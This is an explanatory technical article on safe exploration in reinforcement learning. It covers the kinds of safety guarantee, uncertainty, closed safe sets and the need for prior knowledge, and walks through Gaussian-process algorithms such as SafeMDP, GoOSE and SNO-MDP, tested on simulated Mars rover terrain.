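# Safe exploration without known or deterministic dynamics

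## What safe exploration asks for and what it must assume

Safe exploration is the problem of learning how an environment works without taking a catastrophic action. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its later choices. Any such agent has to explore, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes as taking actions that look worse than the alternatives on present information but help the agent learn about its environment. These are also the actions whose consequences the agent understands least. An agent that makes a bad choice in a video game can start again, but a robot helicopter that does so can crash.

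Researchers have worked on safe exploration for well over a decade, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still calls it a fundamental challenge that limits the use of reinforcement learning in the real world. The paper proves that its own algorithm is safe with high probability throughout learning, "under regularity conditions". Safety guarantees in this literature depend heavily on such conditions, and much of the difference between methods lies in which ones they assume.

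### The model, and when safety has to hold

Nearly all of this work describes the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function T. At each step the agent sees its state s, picks an action a, collects a reward, and moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. If every action in every state has only one possible next state, the dynamics are deterministic. Otherwise they are random (or stochastic). The support of a state and action is the set of next states with probability above zero. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

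Safe exploration also needs a safety function, which scores each state or each state-action pair. A state or pair is unsafe if its score is on the wrong side of a threshold. For a rover on rough ground, the states might be map squares, the actions compass directions, and the safety score a measure of how gentle the slope is. The transition function describes where the rover actually ends up after each action, not how steep the ground is there.

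Much of the work called "safe reinforcement learning" guarantees only that the finished policy is safe, not that training is. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) points out that several well-known families of methods can learn unknown dynamics and unknown dangers but guarantee safety only at deployment. That is enough for someone who trains in a simulator they trust, but not for someone whose robot learns on the job. The paper uses the example of Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two very tall buildings in 1974. A walker in his position wants to find a reliable way across without falling from that height, so he practises on a rope a few feet above the ground.

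### Three strengths of promise

"Safe during learning" can mean several things. A whole-run guarantee, the most demanding, requires that with probability at least 1 − δ the agent takes no unsafe step during the run. A per-step guarantee limits the risk of each individual step, say to 0.1%. An expected-cost constraint limits the average total cost of an episode (one attempt at the task).

The gap between a per-step and a whole-run guarantee is a matter of multiplication. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, score each step by the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these scores is the chance of surviving the whole run, and nobody has to assume that the steps are independent. With a risk of 0.1% on every step, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps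 is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

With a 0.1% risk per step, the chance of surviving 5,000 steps is under 1%. A robot that picks ten actions a second takes its first thousand in less than two minutes. To keep the chance of survival at 95% over those thousand steps, the risk per step would have to be about 0.005%, twenty times smaller, and lower still for a longer run. Roderick and colleagues write that under a per-step guarantee, a long enough run leads to a dangerous action with probability 1. This holds if the risk stays near its permitted level. An agent whose risk shrinks quickly enough could survive forever, but a fixed per-step limit does not guarantee that it will.

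Expected-cost constraints are weaker in a different way. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the constraint as

E[ Σ γ^h · c(s_h, a_h) ] ≤ ξ,

where c is the cost of the step at time h, γ is a discount factor that makes later costs count for less, and ξ is the limit. Suppose that c is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, leave out the discount, and set ξ = 0.1. An agent that takes one unsafe step in every tenth episode meets the constraint. So does an agent that takes a hundred unsafe steps in one episode out of a thousand. If what matters is wear on a gearbox, the two may be about equally acceptable. If one unsafe step destroys the machine, the agent that errs in every tenth episode destroys it a hundred times as often, and the constraint cannot tell them apart.

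Expected cost remains one of the most popular formulations, mainly because it has the same mathematical shape as expected reward, so that existing algorithms can fold the cost into the reward with a multiplier. It also gives some protection against single disasters. Wachi and colleagues cite the inequality

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps],

so a limit of 0.1 expected unsafe steps does cap the chance of any unsafe step at 10% per episode. But then the compounding starts again with episodes in place of steps: at a 10% risk each, the chance of getting through fifty episodes is about half a percent.

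Per-step and whole-run safety guarantees are equivalent only when every step is safe with probability exactly 1. Some formulations in the survey require this, but an agent that learns about danger from noisy measurements normally cannot guarantee it, so the proofs in this field allow a failure probability δ.

### Ignorance and randomness

An agent may be unsure what an action will do because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the agent has not yet learned how the outcome comes about (epistemic uncertainty). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but they could look up the word, while they could not learn how the coin will land by studying.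 *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes the limiting case, in which someone who knows the exact probabilities of the outcomes has no epistemic uncertainty left, even though the outcomes still vary.

Suppose a rover's wheel slips on a certain square 2% of the time. The agent does not know this rate at first. Experience brings its estimate closer to 2% but does not stop the wheel from slipping.

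Randomness also makes it much harder to learn what an action does. If the agent knows that the dynamics are deterministic, one trial of an action in a state shows what it will always do there, but if the dynamics are random, one trial shows only one of the possible outcomes. An action that is fatal one time in a hundred will go well fifty times in a row with probability 0.99^50, about 61%, so fifty good outcomes are weak evidence that an action is safe. An agent bound by a whole-run guarantee could not have run those fifty trials at all.

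What counts as random depends on how finely the model describes the world. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that apparent noise can turn out to have structure when a model tracks more hidden variables. The slipping wheel is random for a rover that measures only its map position, but a soil sensor may make it quite predictable.

Data reduces ignorance only if it carries information about what is unknown. This qualifies the usual slogan that data reduces ignorance and leaves randomness alone, and it matters for safe exploration. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two locations and a hidden bit, fixed in advance by a fair coin. At location 0, every observation is a fresh coin flip, whatever the hidden bit is. At location 1, the observation equals the hidden bit. A single sample at location 1 removes all ignorance about the bit, but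 even a million samples at location 0 don't reduce that ignorance. In a noisy version, where observations at location 1 are wrong 10% of the time, samples from location 0 still contribute nothing. One sample at location 1 is no longer enough, but the remaining ignorance after k samples there is at most 0.6^k.

Young studies prediction, where observing location 1 is harmless. In safe exploration, location 1 corresponds to an untried action, and getting the one sample that would show whether the action is safe requires taking it, which might be fatal.

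### Delayed danger

An agent that knows the safety function perfectly can still end up in an unsafe state. For example, a ledge might sit above a slope with a pit at the bottom. The ledge and the slope have acceptable safety scores and only the pit is unsafe, but every action on the slope leads to the pit. An agent with the rule "never enter an unsafe state" can step from the ledge onto the slope without breaking the rule, but it can't avoid breaking it later. Roderick and colleagues call this delayed danger. Their example is a tightrope walker who has lost his balance but not yet fallen, and who can do nothing to prevent the fall.

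The remedy is to reason about sets of state-action pairs. A set Z is closed if, for every pair (s, a) in Z and every next state s′ with T(s, a, s′) > 0, some action a′ exists with (s′, a′) also in Z. An agent that starts in a closed set can always stay in it, and if every pair in the set has an acceptable safety score, the agent never has to take an unsafe action. On the ledge, the set {wait} is closed, but {wait, step down} is not, because stepping down leads to a state with no allowed action.

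If there is wind, waiting on the ledge might leave the agent where it is with probability 0.999 and blow it onto the slope with probability 0.001. The set {wait} is then no longer closed, and an agent on that ledge is at risk before it takes any action. Closedness depends on which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. This is one reason random dynamics are so much harder to handle than deterministic ones. To be sure that a set is closed, the agent has to know every possible outcome of each action in it, including outcomes it has never seen.

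A closed safe set can still trap an agent where it has nothing more to learn. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) mentions skiers who avoid a slope into a valley with no lift back up. A skier in that valley could stay unharmed forever but would learn nothing more about the mountain. Many methods therefore also require returnability, a safe way back from each new state to the set that the agent already knows to be safe.

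All of this reasoning works backwards from the pit using the transition function T, so an agent that does not know T cannot do it from safety scores alone.

### Why no agent can do this from nothing

Safe exploration is impossible without some prior knowledge. Each family of methods avoids this conclusion by dropping one of the premises behind it.

1. Two environments, Mild and Deadly, have identical transition probabilities and safety scores for every state-action pair that the agent has tried so far.
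2. Every untried action is harmless in Mild and fatal in Deadly.
3. The agent's choices depend only on what it has observed, plus perhaps some coin flips of its own.
4. Nothing that the designers built into the agent rules out either environment.

Until the agent tries something new, its observations follow the same probabilities in Mild as in Deadly. Its choices depend only on those observations, so the probability q that it ever tries something new is also the same in both. In Deadly, q is the probability of catastrophe, so a whole-run guarantee that covers both environments requires q ≤ δ. The agent in Mild therefore never tries anything new with probability at least 1 − δ, even though nothing there could hurt it. Collecting more data does not help, since all the data comes from pairs on which the two environments agree, as with Young's location 0. On the first step the agent has not tried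 anything, so the argument applies to every available action, including standing still.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) presents a compact version called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which, so it can only guess.

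In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents designed to eventually behave optimally in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They show that such an agent has to keep trying everything. They then assume that no course of action in the true environment yields near-maximal reward forever, and prove that for the strongest kind of these agents, any given event either happens or becomes permanently out of reach, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. The theorem need not apply to an agent that only has to handle a narrower class of environments, so the practical question is how to narrow the class without assuming something false.

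The most common escape in reinforcement learning as a whole is to reject premise 2 and assume that no mistake is fatal. Some proofs reset the agent at the start of each episode. Others assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems, such as flying a helicopter, which cannot return to the start after a crash. Another escape is to let the agent ask a mentor, whose answers can differ between Mild and Deadly before the agent has tried anything. Most methods with safety proofs take the remaining escape, which is to reject premise 4 and give the agent some prior knowledge.

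That prior knowledge has two parts: a safe start and a rule for generalizing from tried actions to untried ones. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) call the task "hopeless" unless the agent begins in a safe location, so they give it an initial safe set of states and actions that the designers vouch for. By the argument above, an agent with a safe start but no such rule never leaves this set. If it has only the rule, it has no safe first observation to generalize from.

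The rule must treat uncertainty about different state-action pairs as dependent. Many models assume it is independent because this makes computation easier. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that this assumption does not work for safe exploration, since the agent must learn about a state-action pair before visiting it.

### Smoothness as the linking rule

The usual rule is some form of smoothness: similar situations have similar values. Its simplest version is Lipschitz continuity. A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if, for any two points x and x′,

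|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where d is the distance between them. Say that a rover measures a safety score of 5 where it stands, that anything below 2 is unsafe, and that the score changes by at most 1.5 per metre. Every point within (5 − 2)/1.5 = 2 metres must then be safe, and the rover has learned this without going there. If the true constant is 3 per metre, the score two metres away could be −1, and the rover's certificate is worthless. So the proof needs a value of L that is at least as large as the true one, while a value that is much too large leaves the rover hardly able to move.

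A smoothness assumption has limits even when L is correct. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that sees one input per round and either commits to an existing policy or abstains, which gives a reward of 0 and no information. It compares two reward functions for committing, one that equals 1 everywhere and one that equals 1 − L·d, where d is the distance from a familiar origin. Both are Lipschitz with the same constant, and both equal 1 at the origin. If every input lies at distance T from the origin, where T is the number of rounds, the agent faces the same problem as with Mild and Deadly. When a fair coin picks the reward function, the agent's average loss compared with the best possible behaviour is at least (LT − 1)/2 if it ever commits and at least T/2 if it never does. A Lipschitz rule lets an agent explore outwards from what it knows in short steps,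 measuring after each one, but it doesn't help the agent cross a gap with no safe place to measure.

Lipschitz continuity gives a hard limit and no best guess. A Gaussian process gives both a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. It starts from a kernel k(x, x′), a function that expresses how closely the values at two points go together. Suppose that the agent has measured the unknown function at some points, with results y and measurement noise of variance σ². With the predicted value taken to be 0 before any data, the prediction m and its variance v at a new point x are

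m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

Here k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and the measured points, K is the matrix of kernel values among the measured points, and I is the identity matrix. A cautious agent treats x as safe only if a pessimistic value, m(x) minus some multiple of √v(x), exceeds the threshold.

Suppose the agent has measured a safety score of 2 at one point, the threshold is 0, the kernel is exp(−d²/2), and the noise variance is 0.01. The agent may visit a point only if its lower bound, the prediction minus two standard deviations, is above the threshold. Half a unit from the measurement, the prediction is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so the lower bound is 0.79 and the agent may go there. One unit away, the prediction is 1.20 and the standard deviation is 0.80, so the lower bound is −0.39 and the agent stays away,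 even though the point is probably safe.

This model represents the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The variance v represents ignorance and shrinks as measurements accumulate nearby. The noise σ² represents randomness in the measurements. The formulas include no randomness in the rover's movements.

The remaining term, the RKHS norm, comes in because a proof about one fixed unknown function cannot simply declare that the function came out of a Gaussian process. It needs some limit on how irregular the function can be. RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, roughly the set of functions that one can build by adding up copies of the kernel centred at different points. For f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(xᵢ, x), the squared norm is

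‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ),

and a larger norm permits faster changes:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √( k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) ).

With the same kernel as before, the square root for two points half a unit apart is about 0.485. If the norm is at most 2, the function can change by at most 0.97 over that distance, so a true safety score of 1 guarantees a score above 0 half a unit away. If the norm could be 5, the score there might be as low as −1.4. The designers have to supply an upper bound on the norm, which the proofs use to calculate how many standard deviations of pessimism are enough.

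So far, the function assumed to be smooth has been the safety score. A method can instead assume that the transition function is smooth, and the two assumptions are easy to confuse because their formulas look the same. For any method in this field, a reader can tell them apart by asking what the agent knows beforehand, what is random, and which function is smooth. In SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, the agent knows the transition function, only the measurements are random, and the safety score is smooth. In the algorithm of Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, the agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous, the transitions are random and initially unknown, and a list of analogies between situations replaces the smoothness assumption.

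## Known, deterministic transitions and a smooth safety function

SafeMDP is the standard case because its agent knows so much beforehand. Turchetta and colleagues give the agent a finite set of states, and for every state s and action a, it knows f(s, a), the one state that follows. It does not know the safety function g, which it can measure only at states it visits, and only with noise. It must never visit a state where g is below a threshold h.

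The proof requires only the safety function g to be smooth. The designers supply a kernel, an upper bound B on the squared RKHS norm of g, and a Lipschitz constant L. They need no such numbers for the transition function f, which only specifies how states are connected. Two neighbouring states could have transitions to opposite ends of the map, and the proof would still hold.

SafeMDP extends SafeOpt, an earlier method that tunes a system, such as a flying robot's controller, by trying different settings but never an unsafe one. In a tuning problem, the next trial can use any setting. A rover, however, has to drive to its next measurement and be able to leave afterwards, so SafeMDP adds two conditions on movement to SafeOpt's safety condition.

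### Choosing the next measurement

Before measurement number t, the Gaussian process gives a prediction m(s) and a variance v(s) for every state. The agent keeps the tightest bounds it has had so far:

l_t(s) = max( l_{t−1}(s), m(s) − √β_t · √v(s) ),

u_t(s) = min( u_{t−1}(s), m(s) + √β_t · √v(s) ).

The number β_t sets how pessimistic the agent is. The lower bound starts at h for states in the initial safe set S₀. Lower bounds never fall, so a state that passes the safety test once keeps passing it.

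Write Ŝ_{t−1} for the states that the agent may already visit. The Lipschitz test carries their lower bounds outwards:

S_t = { s : l_t(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in Ŝ_{t−1} }.

For example, suppose an agent is on a line of cells one unit apart, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with h = 0 and L = 0.5. It is at cell 0, the only cell it may visit so far, and the lower bound there is 1.2. The test certifies every cell up to 1.2/0.5 = 2.4 units away. Cells 1 and 2 pass with margins of 0.7 and 0.2, and cell 3 fails with a margin of −0.3.

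Passing this test does not yet make a cell a place to go. The agent must also be able to get there and get back, which two further operators express:

R^reach(S) = S ∪ { s : s = f(s′, a) for some s′ in S and some action a },

R^ret(S, S̄) = S̄ ∪ { s in S : f(s, a) is in S̄ for some action a }.

The first adds to S every state one move away. The second collects the states in S that can get into S̄ in one move. A way back may take more than one move, so the agent applies the return operator again and again, each time with the previous result in place of S̄, until nothing changes. Call the final set R̄^ret(S, S̄). It contains every state with a path of any length into S̄ that stays inside S on the way. The states that the agent may visit next are then

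Ŝ_t = S_t ∩ R^reach(Ŝ_{t−1}) ∩ R̄^ret(S_t, Ŝ_{t−1}).

If the agent can move both ways on the line, cell 1 enters Ŝ_t at once. Cell 2 has passed the safety test but is two moves from cell 0, so it cannot enter until the next iteration.

In a modified map, the step from cell 1 to cell 2 is a drop with no way back up, the only exit from cell 2 leads to cell 3, and a ramp runs from cell 3 to cell 0. Cell 2 still passes the safety test and is one move from cell 1, but the agent stays out because cell 3 has not passed. Suppose the agent then measures at cell 1 and the lower bound there rises to 1.0. This certifies everything within two units of cell 1, including cell 3. The agent may now drop into cell 2, because the route from there through cell 3 to cell 0 crosses only certified cells. The agent knew the possible moves from the start, and learned only that cell 3 was safe.

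Next the agent chooses where to measure. Many states in Ŝ_t are pointless to measure because no result there could enlarge the safe set. The useful ones, the expanders, are

G_t = { s in Ŝ_t : u_t(s) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ outside S_t }.

This is the Lipschitz test again, with the upper bound in place of the lower one. It checks whether the best plausible score at s would certify a state that has not passed yet. In the original line example, suppose the upper bound at cell 0 is 1.8. A score that high would certify cells up to 3.6 units away, including cell 3, so cell 0 is worth measuring again. Once the upper bound falls to 1.4, even the best plausible score would certify cells only up to 2.8 units away, which excludes cell 3, so the agent should measure elsewhere.

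The agent picks the expander with the widest interval u_t − l_t, which is the state it can learn most about from a single noisy sample. It drives there by the shortest safe path, which it finds with Dijkstra's algorithm. That state may be far away, but Turchetta and colleagues accept long drives between measurements to learn as much as possible from each one. The agent stops when no expanders remain or when the widest interval among them is at most a chosen accuracy ε.

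Sometimes safety depends on the action as well as the state. For example, driving down a slope may be safe where driving up it is not. The method handles this by adding an artificial state for each state-action pair. The agent first moves to this artificial state, which has its own safety score, and then to f(s, a). This requires no change to the algorithm.

### What the theorem promises

To say that exploration is complete, one needs to say what a perfect explorer could have found. Turchetta and colleagues imagine an agent that knows g to within ε everywhere in its current safe set S. From S it could expand to

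R_ε(S) = R_ε^safe(S) ∩ R^reach(S) ∩ R̄^ret( R_ε^safe(S), S ),

where R_ε^safe(S) = S ∪ { s : g(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in S }.

Repeating the expansion from S₀ until it adds no new states gives R̄_ε(S₀), the largest region any agent could certify at accuracy ε. R̄₀(S₀) is the corresponding region for an agent with no measurement error.

The theorem assumes that B and L are correct, that the measurement noise averages zero whatever has happened before and stays within σ, that S₀ really is safe, and that the agent can get from any state in S₀ to any other without leaving it. (A single state with an action that leads back to itself is enough.) It also sets

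β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ),

where γ_t is the most information that t measurements could carry about g. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, g(s) ≥ h at every state along the agent's path, and after at most t* measurements

R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ Ŝ_t ⊆ R̄₀(S₀).

Here t* is the smallest whole number with t*/(β_{t*} γ_{t*}) ≥ C·|R̄₀(S₀)|/ε², and C = 8/log(1 + σ⁻²). So the number of measurements grows with the size of the region, and halving ε quadruples the right-hand side. A kernel that lets g change quickly raises γ_t, which increases both the pessimism and the number of measurements.

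This guarantee covers the whole run. Per-step risks don't compound because chance enters the proof only once, in a lemma showing that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true g lies inside the agent's bounds at all states and times simultaneously. If it does, the rest of the proof involves no chance. The Lipschitz test never passes an unsafe state, the agent follows exactly the paths it plans, and a second lemma shows that it can always get from any state in Ŝ_t to any other through states in S_t.

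An exploration can be "complete" in the theorem's sense and still miss safe cells. Suppose that on the line of cells, with L = 0.5, the true score at some cell is 0.4 and the next cell is perfectly safe. No agent can certify that next cell by the Lipschitz test, because the cell before it would need a score of at least 0.5. Cells further back do not help, since a function with this Lipschitz constant cannot rise fast enough to make up for the extra distance. Everything beyond the cell with 0.4 therefore lies outside R̄₀(S₀), and an exploration that ends there counts as complete under the theorem. Placing the cells half a unit apart would lower the score needed to 0.25, so the reach of the guarantee depends partly on how finely the designers have divided up the world.

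β_t is also impractically large. With B = 1, δ = 0.05, a kernel variance of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, γ₁ is about 2.3 for the first measurement, so √β₁ is about 136. The agent would have to subtract 136 standard deviations from its prediction before trusting it. Bringing that margin below 1 at a single point would take more than 180 measurements there even if β_t stayed at β₁, and β_t grows with t.

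### The rover on Mars

The experiment uses Moldovan and Abbeel's setting, a simulated rover on real Martian terrain. The setting is motivated by communication delay, since NASA's Mars Science Laboratory rover can travel 20 metres before it gets new instructions from Earth. Turchetta and colleagues took height data from a satellite camera with a resolution of one metre and ran the rover over an area of 120 by 70 metres, divided into 8,400 cells. Each cell was one metre across, compared with 20 metres in Moldovan and Abbeel's experiment.

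The rover moves up, down, left or right on a grid. It can climb slopes of up to 30°, but the safety threshold is a more cautious 25°, which allows a rise of 47 centimetres on a one-metre step instead of 58. The safety score of a move is the height of the old cell minus that of the new one, so only climbing counts as dangerous and the rover may drive down any slope. In the transition model, the terrain is flat and every neighbouring cell is reachable, and only the heights are unknown. A Gaussian process models the heights, with a lengthscale (roughly, the distance over which heights stay similar) of 14.5 metres, a prior standard deviation of 10 metres and measurement noise of 7.5 centimetres.

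The area has a hill that the rover can't climb and a crater that it can enter but not leave. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it first attempted an unsafe action. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. The four alternatives each lacked something:

- With the safety test but no return condition, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target and explored hardly anything.
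- With the return condition but no safety test, it relied on the flat map, on which every cell is reachable, drove across the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe climb.
- With random actions, it attempted an unsafe move after some exploration.
- With both conditions but no expanders, it stayed safe and covered only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations.

The first two failures show that a safety test alone lets the rover roll into a place it cannot leave, and that a return condition is useless if it counts routes that are too steep to drive.

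The experiment does not test the theorem, because the proof covers a more cautious algorithm that would have taken far more measurements. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β_t at 2, which puts the bounds about 1.4 standard deviations from the prediction. They say this setting aims for safety in each iteration, not over the whole run. If the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are accurate, a move whose lower bound is exactly at the threshold has about an 8% chance of being too steep, although the gap between 25° and 30° gives the rover some protection. They also took the safe set directly from the Gaussian process bounds, used L only to find expanders, and had to tune the model to get both safety and useful exploration at this resolution. The evidence for safety in practice is therefore one map on which a tuned model made no unsafe move.

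### Why the moves are known and deterministic

Turchetta and colleagues concede that MDPs are not deterministic in general, but reply that their framework puts the uncertainty about the environment in the safety function. This is reasonable for the rover, since the operators know which cell lies to the north but not how steep the way there is.

The first benefit of known, deterministic transitions is a simple proof that the agent can return from a state s. When transitions are deterministic, a list of actions from s produces exactly one sequence of states. If the agent knows f and every state in that sequence has passed the safety test, the list is proof that a way back exists. If an action could lead to several states, the same list could produce several sequences, and the agent would need a plan for all of them.

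Knowing the transition function f also separates safety from reachability. Measurements change the agent's estimate of which states are safe, but not the transitions between states. An agent that also had to learn f would have to learn about safety and reachability together, because it could not tell whether a return route exists without driving parts of it, and driving them safely requires a return route.

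That separation keeps the amount of computation small. To find the returnable states, the agent can search backwards from Ŝ_{t−1} through S_t, checking each possible move once, which means at most 33,600 checks on the Martian map. Moldovan and Abbeel's method optimizes over policies that can recover from any visited state. According to Turchetta and colleagues, it has to solve a large linear program at every time step, which is demanding even with few states. They claim that SafeMDP gives similar safety guarantees with less computation.

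Methods that assume known, deterministic transitions leave out any danger in the movement itself. A later paper, *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018), treats wheel slippage as a smooth score that a rover can measure and use to avoid slippery ground. It notes that a rover whose wheels slip badly in one place will probably find similar slip a metre away. In the model, the rover still arrives exactly where its action should take it, however slippery the ground is.

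### Exploring for a reward

SafeMDP maps the whole of the safely reachable region, but most agents have something else to do. The 2018 method of Wachi and colleagues, SafeExpOpt-MDP, adds an unknown reward function and models it with a second Gaussian process. The agent sorts states into safe, unsafe and uncertain. It then solves two planning problems, an optimistic one in which every uncertain state counts as safe and a pessimistic one in which every uncertain state counts as unsafe. With Ĵ for the optimistic value of a state and J̄ for the pessimistic value, it moves to the safe state that maximizes

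J̄ + η·(Ĵ − J̄),

where η is a weight between 0 and 1. The difference Ĵ − J̄ measures what it would be worth to learn that the uncertain states are safe. Suppose one neighbour has a value of 5 in both problems, and another has a pessimistic value of 3 and an optimistic value of 9. With η = 0.5, the setting in the experiments, the second scores 6 and the agent heads that way. With η = 0.2 it scores 4.2 and the agent prefers the sure thing. In either case the next step is to a state that has already passed the safety and return tests, so optimism affects where the agent looks and never what it dares to enter.

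On 100 random grids of 30 by 30 cells, SafeExpOpt-MDP earned 0.774 of the reward of an agent that knew everything, against 0.740 for Moldovan and Abbeel's method and 0.701 for SafeMDP, and it explored the smallest share of the grid. Its lead of 0.034 over Moldovan and Abbeel's method is not very convincing, because the spread for each method is around 0.2. If those spreads are standard deviations from separate runs, the lead is little more than one standard error. The differences were larger in the Martian scenarios. Around Holden Crater, the reward was 67 for SafeExpOpt-MDP, 45 for Moldovan and Abbeel's method and 0 for SafeMDP, which was not looking for reward. An agent that knew the safety function but not the reward got 78, and one that knew both got 458, so most of the shortfall came from not knowing where the reward was.

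Wachi and colleagues prove less about exploration than was proved for SafeMDP. They show that the blended value the agent computes approaches the same blend of the best optimistic and best pessimistic values, but not that the agent's reward ends up close to the best it could safely earn.

GoOSE, short for goal-oriented safe exploration, restores the guarantee. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) criticize earlier methods with exploration guarantees for learning about the entire safe set even when the task concerns a small part of it. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) calls this fault of SafeOpt "undirected" expansion. GoOSE is an add-on to another algorithm, called the oracle, which proposes a state to evaluate without considering safety. If that state is in the certified set, the agent evaluates it. Otherwise, the agent takes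 safe measurements that are informative about the state until it has either certified it or shown that it cannot do so at accuracy ε. If it cannot certify the state, it excludes it and asks the oracle for another.

For this the agent needs a pessimistic set and an optimistic one, built from two versions of the Lipschitz test with the threshold at 0:

p_t(S) = { x : l_t(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0 for some z in S },

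o_t(S) = { x : u_t(z) − L·d(x, z) − ε ≥ 0 for some z in S }.

The agent visits only states in the pessimistic set, and the oracle may propose only states in the optimistic set. Both sets must also satisfy the reach and return conditions. GoOSE repeats each expansion until it can add no more states, whereas SafeMDP expands once per measurement. In a chain of m states where the lower bound at each state already certifies the next, SafeMDP needs m − 1 iterations to certify the whole chain and GoOSE needs one. In the line example, GoOSE would add cell 2 without waiting for a later iteration.

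To choose a measurement, the agent ranks the uncertain states outside the certified set by how useful they are for reaching the goal, for example by the length of the shortest path from each to the goal through the optimistic set. Its targets are the highest-ranked states that a safe measurement could certify. Among the certified states where a measurement could certify a target, it measures at the one whose own safety score is most uncertain. If every state has the same rank, this reduces to SafeMDP's rule. A bad ranking only wastes time, because the safety guarantee and the upper limit on measurements hold for any ranking. If the oracle's proposals depend only on the data, the ones the agent ends up evaluating are guaranteed to be those the oracle would have made if it had been given the safe region at the start.

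The theorem also requires far less pessimism. GoOSE subtracts B + 4σ√(γ_t + 1 + ln(1/δ)) standard deviations, a formula based on a newer result about Gaussian process bounds. The formula gives 2 standard deviations for the same numbers that gave 136 for SafeMDP's first measurement. But in their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues fixed the multiplier at 3 to explore faster than the theorem allows. They again dropped the Lipschitz test from the safe set because the Lipschitz constant is hard to estimate in practice.

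GoOSE was compared with SafeMDP and an adapted SafeExpOpt-MDP on finding a safe path to a given goal. On 800 random grids, GoOSE needed 2.5 times fewer samples than SafeMDP. On 64 tasks at 16 places on Mars, it used 30% of SafeMDP's samples to find a first path, with 12.7% of the exploration cost and 37.8% of the computing time per iteration. SafeExpOpt-MDP used 38.4% of SafeMDP's samples and had only 0.7% of its exploration cost, but took over five times the computing time because it solves two planning problems at every step. It also isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists. To fit its terrain model, GoOSE started each Martian task with 1,000 noisy measurements from random places on the map, as a substitute for satellite images. A robot in an unsurveyed building would not have such measurements.

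Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, return to maximizing reward over time and prove that the resulting policy is nearly optimal. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe region much as SafeMDP does, then fixes the region and looks for reward inside it. In this second stage it treats each state's reward as the upper end of its plausible range, which encourages the agent to try poorly known states. The theorem bounds how far the algorithm falls short of the best policy within R̄_ε(S₀) at all but a limited number of time steps. That limit covers moves as well as measurements, so it depends on the diameter of the environment, which is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between.

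Finishing the first stage can waste a lot of time, so Wachi and Sui add a test for stopping early. The agent assumes that every uncertain state is safe and has the highest plausible reward, while every certified state has the lowest. If the best plan under these assumptions stays inside the certified region, no discovery outside could change what the agent should do, so it moves on to the second stage. The near-optimality theorem still holds with this test, but the test is slow in practice because it treats many states as safe that will probably prove unsafe. A faster variant weights each uncertain state by the probability p that it is safe. In the planning problem, an agent that heads for such a state reaches it with probability p and otherwise enters an imaginary state with no reward and no exit. This randomness represents only the agent's uncertainty about the safety function, and the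 real transitions are still deterministic. The variant has no near-optimality guarantee, but neither form of early stopping affects safety.

On a Martian map of 40 by 30 cells, SNO-MDP earned 0.49 of the reward of an agent with full knowledge. Early stopping raised this to 0.78 and the quicker variant to 0.81, compared with 0.59 for SafeExpOpt-MDP and 0.34 for SafeMDP. No method took an unsafe action, but Wachi and Sui fixed β_t at 2 for the safety bounds, as in the first rover experiment, so the algorithm they tested was again less cautious than the one in the theorem.

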